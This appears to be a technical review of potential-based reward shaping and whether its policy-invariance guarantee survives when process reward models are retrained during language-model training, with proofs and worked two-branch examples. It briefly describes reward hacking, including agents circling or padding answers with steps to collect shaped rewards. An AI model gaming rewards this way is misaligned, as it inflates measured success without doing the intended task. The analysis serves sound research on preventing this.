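# Dynamic potentials and retrained process reward models: when reward shaping still preserves the optimal policy

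## Process rewards, potentials and what policy invariance means

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to a task that otherwise gives reward only at the end, to guide the program. The program may then learn to collect the added rewards and neglect the task. Potential-based reward shaping adds intermediate rewards in a way that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The 1999 proof assumes that the added rewards follow a fixed rule, and a 2012 theorem allows the rule to change during learning. Developers of large language models now also use intermediate rewards, which come from a second model that scores partial answers. Some developers retrain this second model while the language model is still learning, and researchers disagree about whether the guarantee applies to this practice.

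### Writing an answer as a series of decisions

The theory is about Markov decision processes, which have states, actions, a rule for which state follows which action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions; a language model is a policy that gives every possible next action a probability. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward i steps after the start multiplied by γ^i. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

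Text generation fits this framework easily. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one). The action can also be a whole reasoning step, such as a line of algebra. The environment is deterministic, since appending a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The survey also sets γ to 1 for language models, so a reward counts the same wherever it falls in the answer.

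In mathematics and programming, the reward typically comes from a verifier, a program or rule that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against its tests. This outcome reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not, and it is given only at the last token.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes two problems with rewards this sparse. All failed attempts have the same return, so the learner can't distinguish a near miss from nonsense until it first succeeds by chance. After that, it still has to work out which of its actions deserve credit. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm for training a policy from sampled runs, illustrates the credit problem. It weights each token by its reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer. If the only reward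 is for the outcome, that sum is the same for every token. The algorithm then reinforces every token of a correct answer equally, including those in any mistakes the model later corrected.

Sparse rewards can still work. Wang and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained the model to produce long chains of reasoning using outcome rewards and no supervised reasoning data. So the argument for denser rewards is mostly about how many samples training needs.

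A process reward model (PRM) is a learned model that scores the intermediate steps or tokens of an answer. In the survey's formula, the score of a step is the reward for that step, and the return is the sum of the scores. The score can also be treated as a measure of the answer's current state, with the policy rewarded only for changes in that measure. The 1999 theorem covers this second use. Researchers disagree about which of the two uses a given training system makes of the score.

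### The bicycle that went in circles

The standard warning against careless shaping comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

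*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 theorem, uses the example of a row of states with the goal at one end. Each move earns a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. Moving forward and then back therefore earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. The agent can repeat this forever and collect more than any finite reward at the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move back fixes the problem, because a round trip then earns −2, as it did under the original rewards.

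*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives an example from football. A robot rewarded for getting the ball may vibrate against it, touching it repeatedly without ever trying to score. Such behaviour is usually called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without raising success at the intended task.

If each plausible-looking step earns a positive score and the return is the sum of these scores, a language model can earn more by adding steps, whether or not they help. This is similar to riding in circles, except that the model never returns to an earlier state, because every token makes the text longer.

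### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which added rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which stands for how promising the state is. Then add to the reward of each step from s to the next state s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original. This property is called policy invariance, and it holds for any choice of Φ, subject to a condition on the end of the run described below.

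The reason is a cancellation. Take a run of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, and add up the shaping rewards with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle enters once with a plus and once with a minus. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. For a run of N steps the result is

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

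The agent has no influence on Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state. If the other extra term, γᴺΦ(s_N), is zero, shaping shifts the return of every run from that state by the same amount. Expected returns shift by that amount too, so the differences between policies stay the same. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that in tasks that never end, γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero as N grows if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

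Klassen's slides give the proof in another form, which makes no mention of whole runs. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

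Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

The same identity holds for any policy, not only the optimal one. Its value in the shaped task is its value in the original task minus Φ(s). A policy that falls 0.01 short of the best in one task therefore falls 0.01 short in the other. For language models, this is more useful than the result for optimal policies, since nobody trains a language model to an optimum.

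A bad potential does limited harm. Parr mentions slower convergence and wasted exploration. The ideal potential is the optimal value function. If Φ(s) equals the best expected return from s, then on average the best action earns a shaped reward of zero and any worse action immediately earns a negative one. Anyone who knew that function would not need to train. Ng and colleagues built rougher potentials from the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals reached, and found that these could cut learning time substantially.

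Conversely, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling all rewards by a positive factor may lead to worse policies, "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process), as Ng and colleagues put it. For example, suppose that γ is 1 and the added rewards sum to 2 along one route between two states and to 1 along another. No potential could produce these rewards, because a potential gives both routes the same sum. We can then choose an environment where the second route is better by half a point in the original task, and the added rewards will reverse the order.

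So the converse applies to shaping rules that must preserve the optimal policies in every environment. In a particular environment, a rule of some other form may also preserve them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result to describe every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies.

### What has to hold where an answer ends

When a run ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that it can change which policy is optimal. In his example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Since the current state has a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1000γ for entering the first state and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The agent therefore prefers the state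 with no reward of its own whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops. The 1999 paper instead left the shaping reward undefined for actions taken from goal states. That doesn't fix the problem, because a goal state's potential enters the sum on the step into it, and no action is taken from it afterward. His rule also covers runs that stop only because time is up. An answer that hits a length limit therefore needs potential zero, even if the same text keeps its ordinary potential when it occurs partway through a longer answer.

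The proof doesn't strictly require finished answers to have zero potential. Bahrpeyma gives the weaker condition that the leftover term must not depend on the actions. If γ is 1, every finished answer could have a potential of 7 without changing any ranking. If γ is below 1, the same potential can change rankings, because the leftover term, γᴺ times 7, depends on the length of the answer, which the policy chooses.

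For text, this is the condition that matters most. The state is the text itself, so a prompt has as many final states as possible answers, whereas a maze may have only one exit. A PRM whose scores serve as potentials breaks the condition as soon as it scores two finished answers differently.

In text generation, only one route leads from the prompt to any given text, namely its own tokens in order. For any scheme of token rewards with γ = 1, we can therefore define the potential of a text as the sum of the rewards along its route, starting from zero at the prompt. Each reward is then the difference between two successive potentials. Every scheme of added rewards thus has the potential-based form, even one that rewards padding, so the form alone does not show that a scheme is safe. Safety depends on the total the scheme adds to each finished answer. If the total is the same for all answers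 to a prompt, their ranking does not change. If it varies, the best policy can survive only if the variation is too small, or falls on the wrong answers, to overturn the differences in outcome.

### An example with two branches

Suppose a model can begin its answer to a prompt with step A or step B. It reaches a correct answer with probability 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B. The outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so these probabilities are also the expected outcome rewards, and A is better than B by 0.4.

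Now suppose the potential comes from the scores of an inaccurate PRM. The PRM scores the prompt 0.5, the text through step A 0.3 and the text through step B 0.9. Finished answers have a potential of 0. If γ is 1 and, for simplicity, the rest of the answer counts as one further step, the sums are as follows.

| | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome reward | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Shaping reward on the opening step | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
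| Shaping reward on the rest of the answer | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |
| Expected shaped return | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The PRM scores B three times as high as A, so the first step into B receives a bonus, but later shaping rewards cancel it. For both A and B, the shaping rewards sum to −0.5, the negative of the prompt's potential, so the gap between them is still 0.4. The guarantee is about whole returns because a learner that used only the first reward would choose B.

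Dropping the shaping reward on the final step, because the verifier now supplies the real reward, can change the optimal policy. In the example, it leaves A with 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and B with 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the worse step gets the higher return. Grześ had proposed something similar in earlier work, with a shaping reward of zero on the transition into the goal. In his 2017 paper, he explains the general problem, which is that differences in the potential of the state before the goal then still affect the return.

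Training objectives for language models often also include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Shaping still preserves the optimal policy here, because it subtracts the same 0.5 from the reward of every answer to this prompt and so doesn't change the trade-off between reward and penalty.

This guarantee depends on the PRM's scores staying fixed. The policy receives 0.9 for arriving at B and loses 0.9 for leaving it, so the two cancel. But a developer who noticed how badly this PRM judges the two steps would want to correct it. Training proceeds in update rounds, each a cycle of sampling answers, scoring them and updating the policy. A few rounds would supply enough finished answers to show that B succeeds less often than A. The developer could then retrain the PRM so that B's score falls towards 0.4 and A's rises towards 0.8. What happens to the guarantee if the scores change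 while the policy is still learning from them?

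## The case that a changing potential is harmless

Before 2012, researchers who adjusted a potential during training had no proof that this was safe. Laud argued in a 2004 doctoral thesis that the potential must converge before the agent can, and several methods made the potential converge first. A planning-based method that Grześ and Kudenko published in 2008 did not force the potential to converge, but the agent still reached an optimal policy. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) explained how this is possible. If its theorem carries over to PRMs, the developer in the two-branch example can correct the scores after every update round without changing which answer is best.

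### The 2012 theorem

Devlin and Kudenko add only a time label to the shaping reward. For a step from state s, where the agent arrived at time t, to state s′, where it arrives at time t′, the added reward is

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

The shaping reward uses the potential each state had when the agent arrived there, even if that potential changes before the agent leaves.

The proof compares the return of one run with and without shaping. Let the run pass through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, let rⱼ be the task's own reward for the step out of sⱼ, and write Φⱼ for Φ(sⱼ, tⱼ). Without shaping, the return is

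U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With shaping, each reward gains two terms:

U_Φ = (r₀ + γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(r₁ + γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(r₂ + γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

Now collect the task rewards, the potentials with a plus sign and the potentials with a minus sign:

U_Φ = U + (γΦ₁ + γ²Φ₂ + γ³Φ₃ + …) − (Φ₀ + γΦ₁ + γ²Φ₂ + γ³Φ₃ + …).

The two brackets are identical except for Φ₀, so

U_Φ = U − Φ₀.

The shaped return is the ordinary return minus the potential of the first state, read at the moment the run began. To get from runs to actions, start in state s at time t and average over all the runs that can follow action a. Every one of them loses the same Φ(s, t), so the average does too:

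Q_Φ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, t).

The amount lost does not depend on a. The best action therefore stays the best, as in the 1999 theorem.

### Any sequence of numbers will do

The cancellation holds even if the potentials are inaccurate, change quickly or do not depend on the state. Suppose γ is 1 and the three states of a short run receive the potentials 12, 40 and 3, with 0 at the end. The shaping rewards are 28, −37 and −3, which sum to −12. If the second and third potentials were 7 and 500 instead, the rewards would be −5, 493 and −500, and the sum would still be −12. The potentials could be random, come from a neural network that was just updated, or be chosen by an adversary. They cancel within each run, not just on average, so the proof needs no assumption about their distribution.

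The training program must read each state's potential once and use that value twice, as a gain when the agent enters the state and as a loss when it leaves. If the program reads the potential again on leaving, after an update, the two values differ and a remainder stays in the return. In language-model training, the PRM normally stays fixed while it scores a batch of answers, so two readings would give the same value.

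The number left over, Φ₀, must also be fixed before the agent acts. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), which accepts the 2012 guarantee, recounts the failure of a related method. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues found a way to turn any reward rule into a time-varying potential over states and actions together, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the optimal policy. With such a potential, the leftover number depends on the first action as well as the first state, so different actions lose different amounts. The algorithm preserves the ranking of actions only if it adds the potential back before comparing them.

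A potential that depends only on the text so far avoids this problem, because the text exists before the model picks the next token. The potential may also depend on the whole history of the run. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a version of the result for agents that act over several turns. Each turn has its own potential function of that history, and shaping with these potentials preserves the best actions if the potentials are bounded, the terminal potential is zero, and the shaping reward uses the same discount as the return.

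### What the proof leaves unstated

The 2012 proof doesn't mention bounds or terminal potentials. It rearranges infinite sums, which is valid only if each sum converges. The sums converge when γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, a condition that Bahrpeyma adds when restating the theorem.

In a task with finitely many states, a fixed potential is always bounded, but a changing one may not be. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potentials in one region of the environment start at 1 and grow by a ninth at every step. For an agent that stays in that region, the discounted potential γᴺΦ(s_N) is 1 for every N. This adds 1 to the agent's shaped return that it would not get elsewhere, which can outweigh a small difference in real reward.

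This is not a practical worry for language models, because answers are finite and PRM scores usually lie between 0 and 1. The other omission matters more. An infinite run has no last state, so the proof does not cover the potential of a finished answer. Grześ stated five years later that this potential must be zero, and that rule has to hold for every version of the PRM. Retraining won't ensure this by itself, because a PRM that has learned to predict success will score a finished answer near 1 if it looks right and near 0 if it looks wrong. The developer therefore has to replace the finished answer's score with zero, and keep doing so after each retraining.

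### Why a changing potential is more than a head start

In Q-learning, the algorithm that Devlin and Kudenko studied, adding a fixed potential is equivalent to changing the initial estimates. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After a step with reward r, it moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with a fixed potential Φ and a table of zeros behaves exactly like an unshaped learner whose table starts at Q(s, a) = Φ(s), provided that both choose actions by the differences between table entries, as most methods do. Experience gradually overwrites these starting values.

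Initialising a learner's Q-values with the potential can't account for later changes to that potential. Take a state s with potential 10 and two actions, a and b. Action a leads to s′, whose potential is 10 when training begins but 30 by the time the agent first arrives there. Let the learning rate α be 0.5, the discount factor γ be 1 and the task reward be 0. The shaped learner starts with every Q-value at 0. It moves its Q-value for a halfway towards 30 − 10 = 20, which gives 10. Its Q-value for b is still 0, so it now prefers a. The unshaped learner starts with every Q-value at 10. Its update for a also has a target of 10, so it still values a and b equally. Devlin and Kudenko derive the general formula for this discrepancy, αγ[Φ(s′, t′) − Φ(s′, t₀)], where t₀ is the start of training and t′ is the time the agent arrives at s′. The discrepancy affects only the action just taken, so it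 can change the ranking of the actions.

They also considered rewriting the table whenever the potential changes, but that would erase what the agent had learned. They conclude that no choice of starting values can have the same effect as a changing potential. This is useful to a developer who retrains a PRM, because corrections made halfway through training still affect the learner.

The example also shows a weakness, because the shaped learner prefers action a for no good reason until further experience corrects it. Devlin and Kudenko argue that such effects are temporary in single-agent tasks, under the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge. *A Variance Minimization Approach to Temporal-Difference Learning* (2024) warns, however, that the Q-values are not guaranteed to converge if the potential never does. The true shaped values Q(s, a) − Φ(s, t) do keep changing with the potential,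 although the values of all actions in a state change by the same amount. But the theorem is about which policies are best, and it does not establish that a learner will find them while its rewards keep changing. Devlin and Kudenko tested that by experiment.

### Random potentials in a maze and a coordination game

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step carried a penalty of 1 and reaching the goal earned 100. An agent that had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps started over. Some agents learned without shaping. For others, each state was given a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it, so a single shaping reward could be almost 50 times the size of the step penalty. For a third group, the potentials were drawn at random between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which on average rewarded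 the agent for moving away from the goal. Exploration fell from 40% of moves to none over the first 500 episodes. Devlin and Kudenko ran each condition for 1,000 episodes and repeated it 100 times.

The agents in all three conditions learned the 41-step route, though the shaped agents took longer. Devlin and Kudenko call this the first published example of an agent that converges even though its shaping rewards are known never to converge. They attribute the delay to their choice of potentials, which were either uninformative or misleading.

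The result refutes the claim that the potential must settle first, but it is an easier test than it looks. If every state's potential is drawn from the same range of 0 to 50, the average shaping reward for a step is zero, and the agent only has to learn despite the noise. The misleading potentials average half the distance from the goal, so they amount to a fixed potential plus noise. Neither potential responded to what the agent had learned, whereas a retrained PRM does.

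The second experiment used a game for two agents, each of which can choose a or b. The first agent's opening move takes both agents either to a safe state, which leads to a reward of 5, or to a state where they must choose again. There they earn 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. The game has three Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour: both choose a, both choose b, or they take the safe route. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, had already proved that fixed potentials leave the equilibria of a game unchanged. The 2012 proof extends this to changing potentials.

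Here too the potentials were random, and one version favoured the bad outcome. In that version, the mismatch state had a potential between 35 and 50, and every other state had one between 0 and 15. With γ = 0.99, entering the mismatch state earned a bonus of at least 0.99 × 35 − 15 = 19.65, more than the reward for coordinating. Over 100 repetitions of 500 episodes, the agents never settled on a mismatch, because they lost the bonus when they left the state. Agents without shaping learned to coordinate in fewer than 10% of cases. Both groups of shaped agents did so more often, because the random rewards changed how they explored. The changing potential did not change the set of equilibria, but it did affect which of them the agents reached.

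### A stronger result for policy gradients

Developers train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's parameters directly instead of learning a table of values. A stronger result holds for the simplest of these methods. It applies to every update, even if training never gets near an optimum.

REINFORCE multiplies each token's reward-to-go by ∇log π(a | s), the change in the parameters that would make the token more likely. Suppose that γ is 1 and finished answers have potential zero. If G(sₜ) is the reward-to-go from the outcome alone, the shaped reward-to-go is

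G(sₜ) + [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] + [Φ(sₜ₊₂) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] + … + [0 − Φ(last state before the end)] = G(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ).

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for language agents, with a general discount factor and an explicit terminal term.

Shaping thus subtracts Φ(sₜ) from the weight of whichever token the model picks at that point. A quantity that depends on the state but not on the action is a baseline, and baselines have no effect on the expected update. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the short proof. The probability of a token times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability itself, so the average contribution of the baseline is

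Σ π(a | s) Φ(s) ∇log π(a | s) = Φ(s) Σ ∇π(a | s) = Φ(s) ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible next tokens. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a change that made every token more likely is impossible, and the pushes on the different tokens cancel. The baseline may even be random, as *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, provided that it does not depend on the action.

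When the PRM is fixed for an update round, its score for a piece of text does not depend on which token the policy samples next. The expected update is therefore exactly the one that the outcome reward alone would have produced from the same policy. This holds in every round, however the PRM changed between rounds, even if it was repeatedly retrained on the policy's own answers.

To illustrate this with the two-branch example, suppose retraining changes the PRM's score from 0.5 to 0.6 for the prompt, from 0.3 to 0.75 for A, and from 0.9 to 0.35 for B.

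| After retraining | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome reward | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Shaping reward on the opening step | 0.75 − 0.6 = +0.15 | 0.35 − 0.6 = −0.25 |
| Shaping reward on the rest of the answer | 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 | 0 − 0.35 = −0.35 |
| Expected shaped return | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Before retraining, the shaped returns were 0.3 and −0.1. Retraining raised the prompt's score by 0.1, which lowered both returns by 0.1 and left the gap between them at 0.4.

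The expected update depends only on that gap in return. If a single parameter, the log-odds of A against B, controls the choice and the model picks A with probability p, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for A and −p for B. Averaging over the two choices gives an expected update of p(1 − p) times the gap. At p = 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the update is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 whether the model is trained without shaping, with the original PRM or with the retrained one.

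Retraining does change how noisy the updates are. After step A, the rest of the answer has a weight of 1 − Φ(A) if it succeeds and −Φ(A) if it fails. With the original score of 0.3, the mean square of this weight is 0.8 × 0.7² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.41. With the retrained score of 0.75, it is about 0.16, close to the lowest value that any score could give. After step B, retraining lowers the mean square from 0.49 to about 0.24. Smaller weights generally make updates less noisy, so the model needs fewer samples to learn the same thing. The best baseline is roughly the policy's current chance of success, which changes as the policy improves. On this view, the reason to retrain a PRM is to keep up with that change, and retraining does not make the shaping less safe.

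If shaping never changes the expected update, as in this derivation, the policy cannot learn anything from a PRM that it would not eventually have learned from the outcome reward. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave up the cancellation. They discount future rewards more steeply when adding them up than when computing the differences in potential, so the potentials of intermediate states remain in the return. They acknowledge that the construction is no longer policy-invariant. Their potentials come from a frozen model that judges how much of a task an agent has completed. Across three language models and two simulated environments, success rates were 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points higher than with outcome-only training. Because the main comparison was not with ordinary potential-based shaping, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from giving up the cancellation.

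The result also requires the algorithm to use the full reward-to-go. Many systems instead estimate advantages with a critic or normalise rewards across a group of answers, and the derivation as it stands does not cover them. Even where the result applies, it holds only for the average update. Two training runs with different PRMs will still sample different answers and may end with different policies.

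### A potential that improves during training

Müller and Kudenko based a method for robots on the 2012 theorem, which they cite to justify improving the potential throughout training. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, compares pairs of camera images from the agent's own attempts and picks the one closer to the goal. They use these preferences to train a smaller network that scores single images. The potential is this score scaled to between 0 and 0.9, except in terminal states, where it is zero. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the final step still has a positive reward after the previous state's potential is subtracted. Every 4,000 steps, the system collects 20 new comparisons and retrains the scoring network.

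Müller and Kudenko tested this on seven simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, a window or a microwave, with five runs per method on each. Shaping outperformed the sparse reward on all seven. They also compared shaping with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns scores from the same kind of preferences but uses them directly as reward. To make the comparison fair, they added the sparse task reward to those scores. RL-VLM-F did about as well as shaping on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on three others, where mistakes in the preferences had created the wrong incentives.

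The vision-language models' preferences were right in 48% to 75% of cases, depending on the task, while always choosing the same image would have been right 49.5% of the time. On the two tasks where the models did no better than chance, shaping helped only slightly, but results were no worse than with the sparse reward. In a further test on opening a door, with 20 runs per setting, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with an artificial judge whose accuracy they could set. Even when every preference was wrong, the agents learned the task, though they started slowly. This was a harder test than the random numbers in the maze because the potential was both misleading and changing.

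Müller and Kudenko do not test the 2012 construction exactly. Their agent learns from a store of past steps, and after each retraining the system recomputes all the stored shaping rewards with the newest potential, so both potentials in a step come from the same version. Bahrpeyma points out that this relabelling does not reproduce the 2012 pairing, which uses each state's potential as it was when the agent visited that state. The learner instead faces a series of tasks with fixed potentials, each covered by the 1999 theorem. Neither theorem covers whether the learner copes with the switch from one task to the next, which is a question about optimisation. Müller and Kudenko themselves warn that frequent changes in the rewards may hinder convergence.

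Their potential also depends on the policy in only a limited way. The agent's behaviour determines which images the system compares, but the vision-language model stays fixed and evaluates each image against a written description of the goal. A PRM retrained on a policy's successes and failures depends on that policy much more directly.

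## The case that the guarantee lapses when the potential learns from the policy

Some researchers think the guarantee ends when the potential depends on the policy in this way. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach that view about their own potential in *Length Value Model*. They trained a model to predict, at every token, how much of the answer remains. Each token earns a fixed reward of −(1 − γ), and later rewards are discounted, so a text with n tokens left has a value of −(1 − γⁿ). With γ = 0.999, that is about −0.10 for 100 remaining tokens and −0.63 for 1,000. The value approaches zero as the answer nears its end.

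Zhang and colleagues suggest using this prediction as a potential. Shaping would then reward each token that brings the answer closer to its end. It would not make the policy prefer short answers overall, because the terms telescope and a finished answer has potential zero. This argument assumes that the potential stays fixed while the policy trains, but the expected remaining length depends on the policy. If training teaches a policy to check its work, a half-finished proof has more tokens to come than before, and a length model retrained on the new answers will give the same text a lower value. Zhang and colleagues write that the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly" if a developer updates the potential and the policy together. They advise pretraining the potential and then freezing it.

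This advice is a precaution with no experiment behind it. They trained no policy with the potential, frozen or updated, and they give no example in which updating it changes the best policy. The word "directly" also leaves room for an indirect argument, which the 2012 proof might provide.

### Which decision process the guarantee is about

Bahrpeyma accepts the 2012 theorem but limits its scope. In the two-branch example, retraining changed the shaping reward for writing A from −0.2 to +0.15. A Markov decision process has only one expected reward for a given action in a given state, so the shaped task is not a Markov decision process if the state is just the text. It is one if the state also includes whatever determines the PRM's scores. On this view, the guarantee holds for the process with the enlarged state, and whether it applies to the original task depends on what had to be added.

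Bahrpeyma distinguishes five cases. The table gives an example of each from language-model training.

| What the potential depends on | Example | What the state must include besides the text |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule fixed in advance | The developer multiplies the PRM's scores by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over 1,000 update rounds | The round number |
| A running summary that follows from its last value and the latest events | An opening step gets a lower potential the more often the policy has tried it | The count for each opening step |
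| The learner's own parameters, stored data or current policy | The developer retrains the PRM on the policy's latest answers after every round | The parameters of the PRM and the policy, and the data that determine the next retraining |
| The full history, with no adequate summary | A language model scores each step after reading a log of every answer since training began | The whole log |
| Information from after the step | The system scores a stored answer partly with the original PRM and partly with a later one | No addition helps, because the potentials no longer match |

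A fixed schedule causes little trouble, since the round number is easy to add to the state and the policy cannot affect it. The weight must be part of the potential, so the shaping reward is γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w is the weight when the agent leaves s and w′ the weight when it arrives at s′. Multiplying the whole difference by w instead can leave terms that do not cancel when the rewards are summed. If the weight changes only between update rounds, it is the same throughout an answer and the two formulas agree. Counts are also manageable if they contain everything the potential depends on.

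A retrained PRM depends on the learner's own parameters and data, so the enlarged state contains billions of numbers that change according to the training algorithm. Bahrpeyma points out that standard results about learning require this process to be stationary, which nobody has shown, and concludes that invariance in the original task "does not follow and should not be claimed".

Enlarging the process can also change what the guarantee covers. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues in which the state includes everything the learner knows. One version of the theorem concerns which learning algorithm is best across many tasks, rather than which policy is best in one. In another version, for ordinary reinforcement learning, the shaped policy's real return eventually comes within any chosen margin of the optimum if the potential is bounded and only increases during training.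 A retrained PRM does not meet the second condition, because corrections also lower scores, as they did for step B.

However, the argument is too weak to support the claim that invariance does not follow. A shaped reward that depends on more than the text may still rank policies correctly. The 2012 cancellation holds within each run, whatever the PRM's scores depend on, so under its conditions shaping subtracts the same amount from the returns of two policies that answer the same prompt. But when the PRM changes, no single table or network that takes only the text as input can give the correct shaped value throughout training, so a learner that relies on such estimates has to keep relearning them.

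Bahrpeyma classifies a method by Adamczyk and colleagues as preserving the optimal policies exactly, which supports this narrower reading. The method uses the learner's current value estimate as its potential, so the potential depends on the learner's parameters as directly as a retrained PRM does. Bahrpeyma explains that the classification covers only the form of the shaping reward, not the rule for updating the potential or any deep-learning system built on it. The disagreement with the 2012 view is therefore mostly about implementation.

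### When a score changes between arrival and departure

The most concrete way for an implementation to fail is to break the pairing of potentials, so that the value added when the policy arrives at a text is not the value subtracted when it leaves. Suppose a program uses the old PRM's scores, Φ, for arrivals and a retrained PRM's scores, Φ′, for departures. With γ = 1, a run of three steps then has the total

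[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ′(s₁)] + [0 − Φ′(s₂)] = −Φ(s₀) + [Φ(s₁) − Φ′(s₁)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ′(s₂)].

Each intermediate text leaves a remainder equal to the amount by which retraining lowered its score. The policy therefore receives a bonus for every text the old PRM overrated and a penalty for every text it underrated.

In the two-branch example, this reverses the ranking:

| | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
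| Expected outcome reward | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Shaping reward on the opening step (old PRM) | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Shaping reward on the rest of the answer (new PRM) | 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 | 0 − 0.35 = −0.35 |
| Expected shaped return | −0.15 | 0.45 |

A stays ahead by 0.4 under either PRM alone, but using both puts B ahead by 0.6. B wins because retraining corrected its inflated score after the policy had already received 0.4 for reaching it, and the policy then lost only 0.35 on leaving.

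More accurate retraining does not help. If the new PRM gave the exact chances of success, 0.8 and 0.4, the score subtracted on departure would cancel the expected outcome reward, leaving 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 for A and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for B. The policy would then learn only from the old PRM's scores, including their mistakes.

Bahrpeyma describes the opposite mismatch, in which a program keeps the recorded departure value and recomputes the arrival value with a newer potential. In the example, this would increase A's lead, because it rewards texts whose scores went up. But it can give the worse step the higher return. Suppose the old PRM ranked the steps correctly but exaggerated the gap, scoring A at 1.0 and B at 0.15, and retraining corrects these scores to 0.8 and 0.4. Then A's return is 0.8 + (0.8 − 0.5) − 1.0 = 0.1 and B's is 0.4 + (0.4 − 0.5) − 0.15 = 0.15.

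### Stored answers and answers that outlast a PRM

The most obvious way to mix two versions of the potential is to reuse old data. Many algorithms save past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If the program saves one of a step's two potentials with the step and looks up the other when it reuses the step, it creates the mismatch above.

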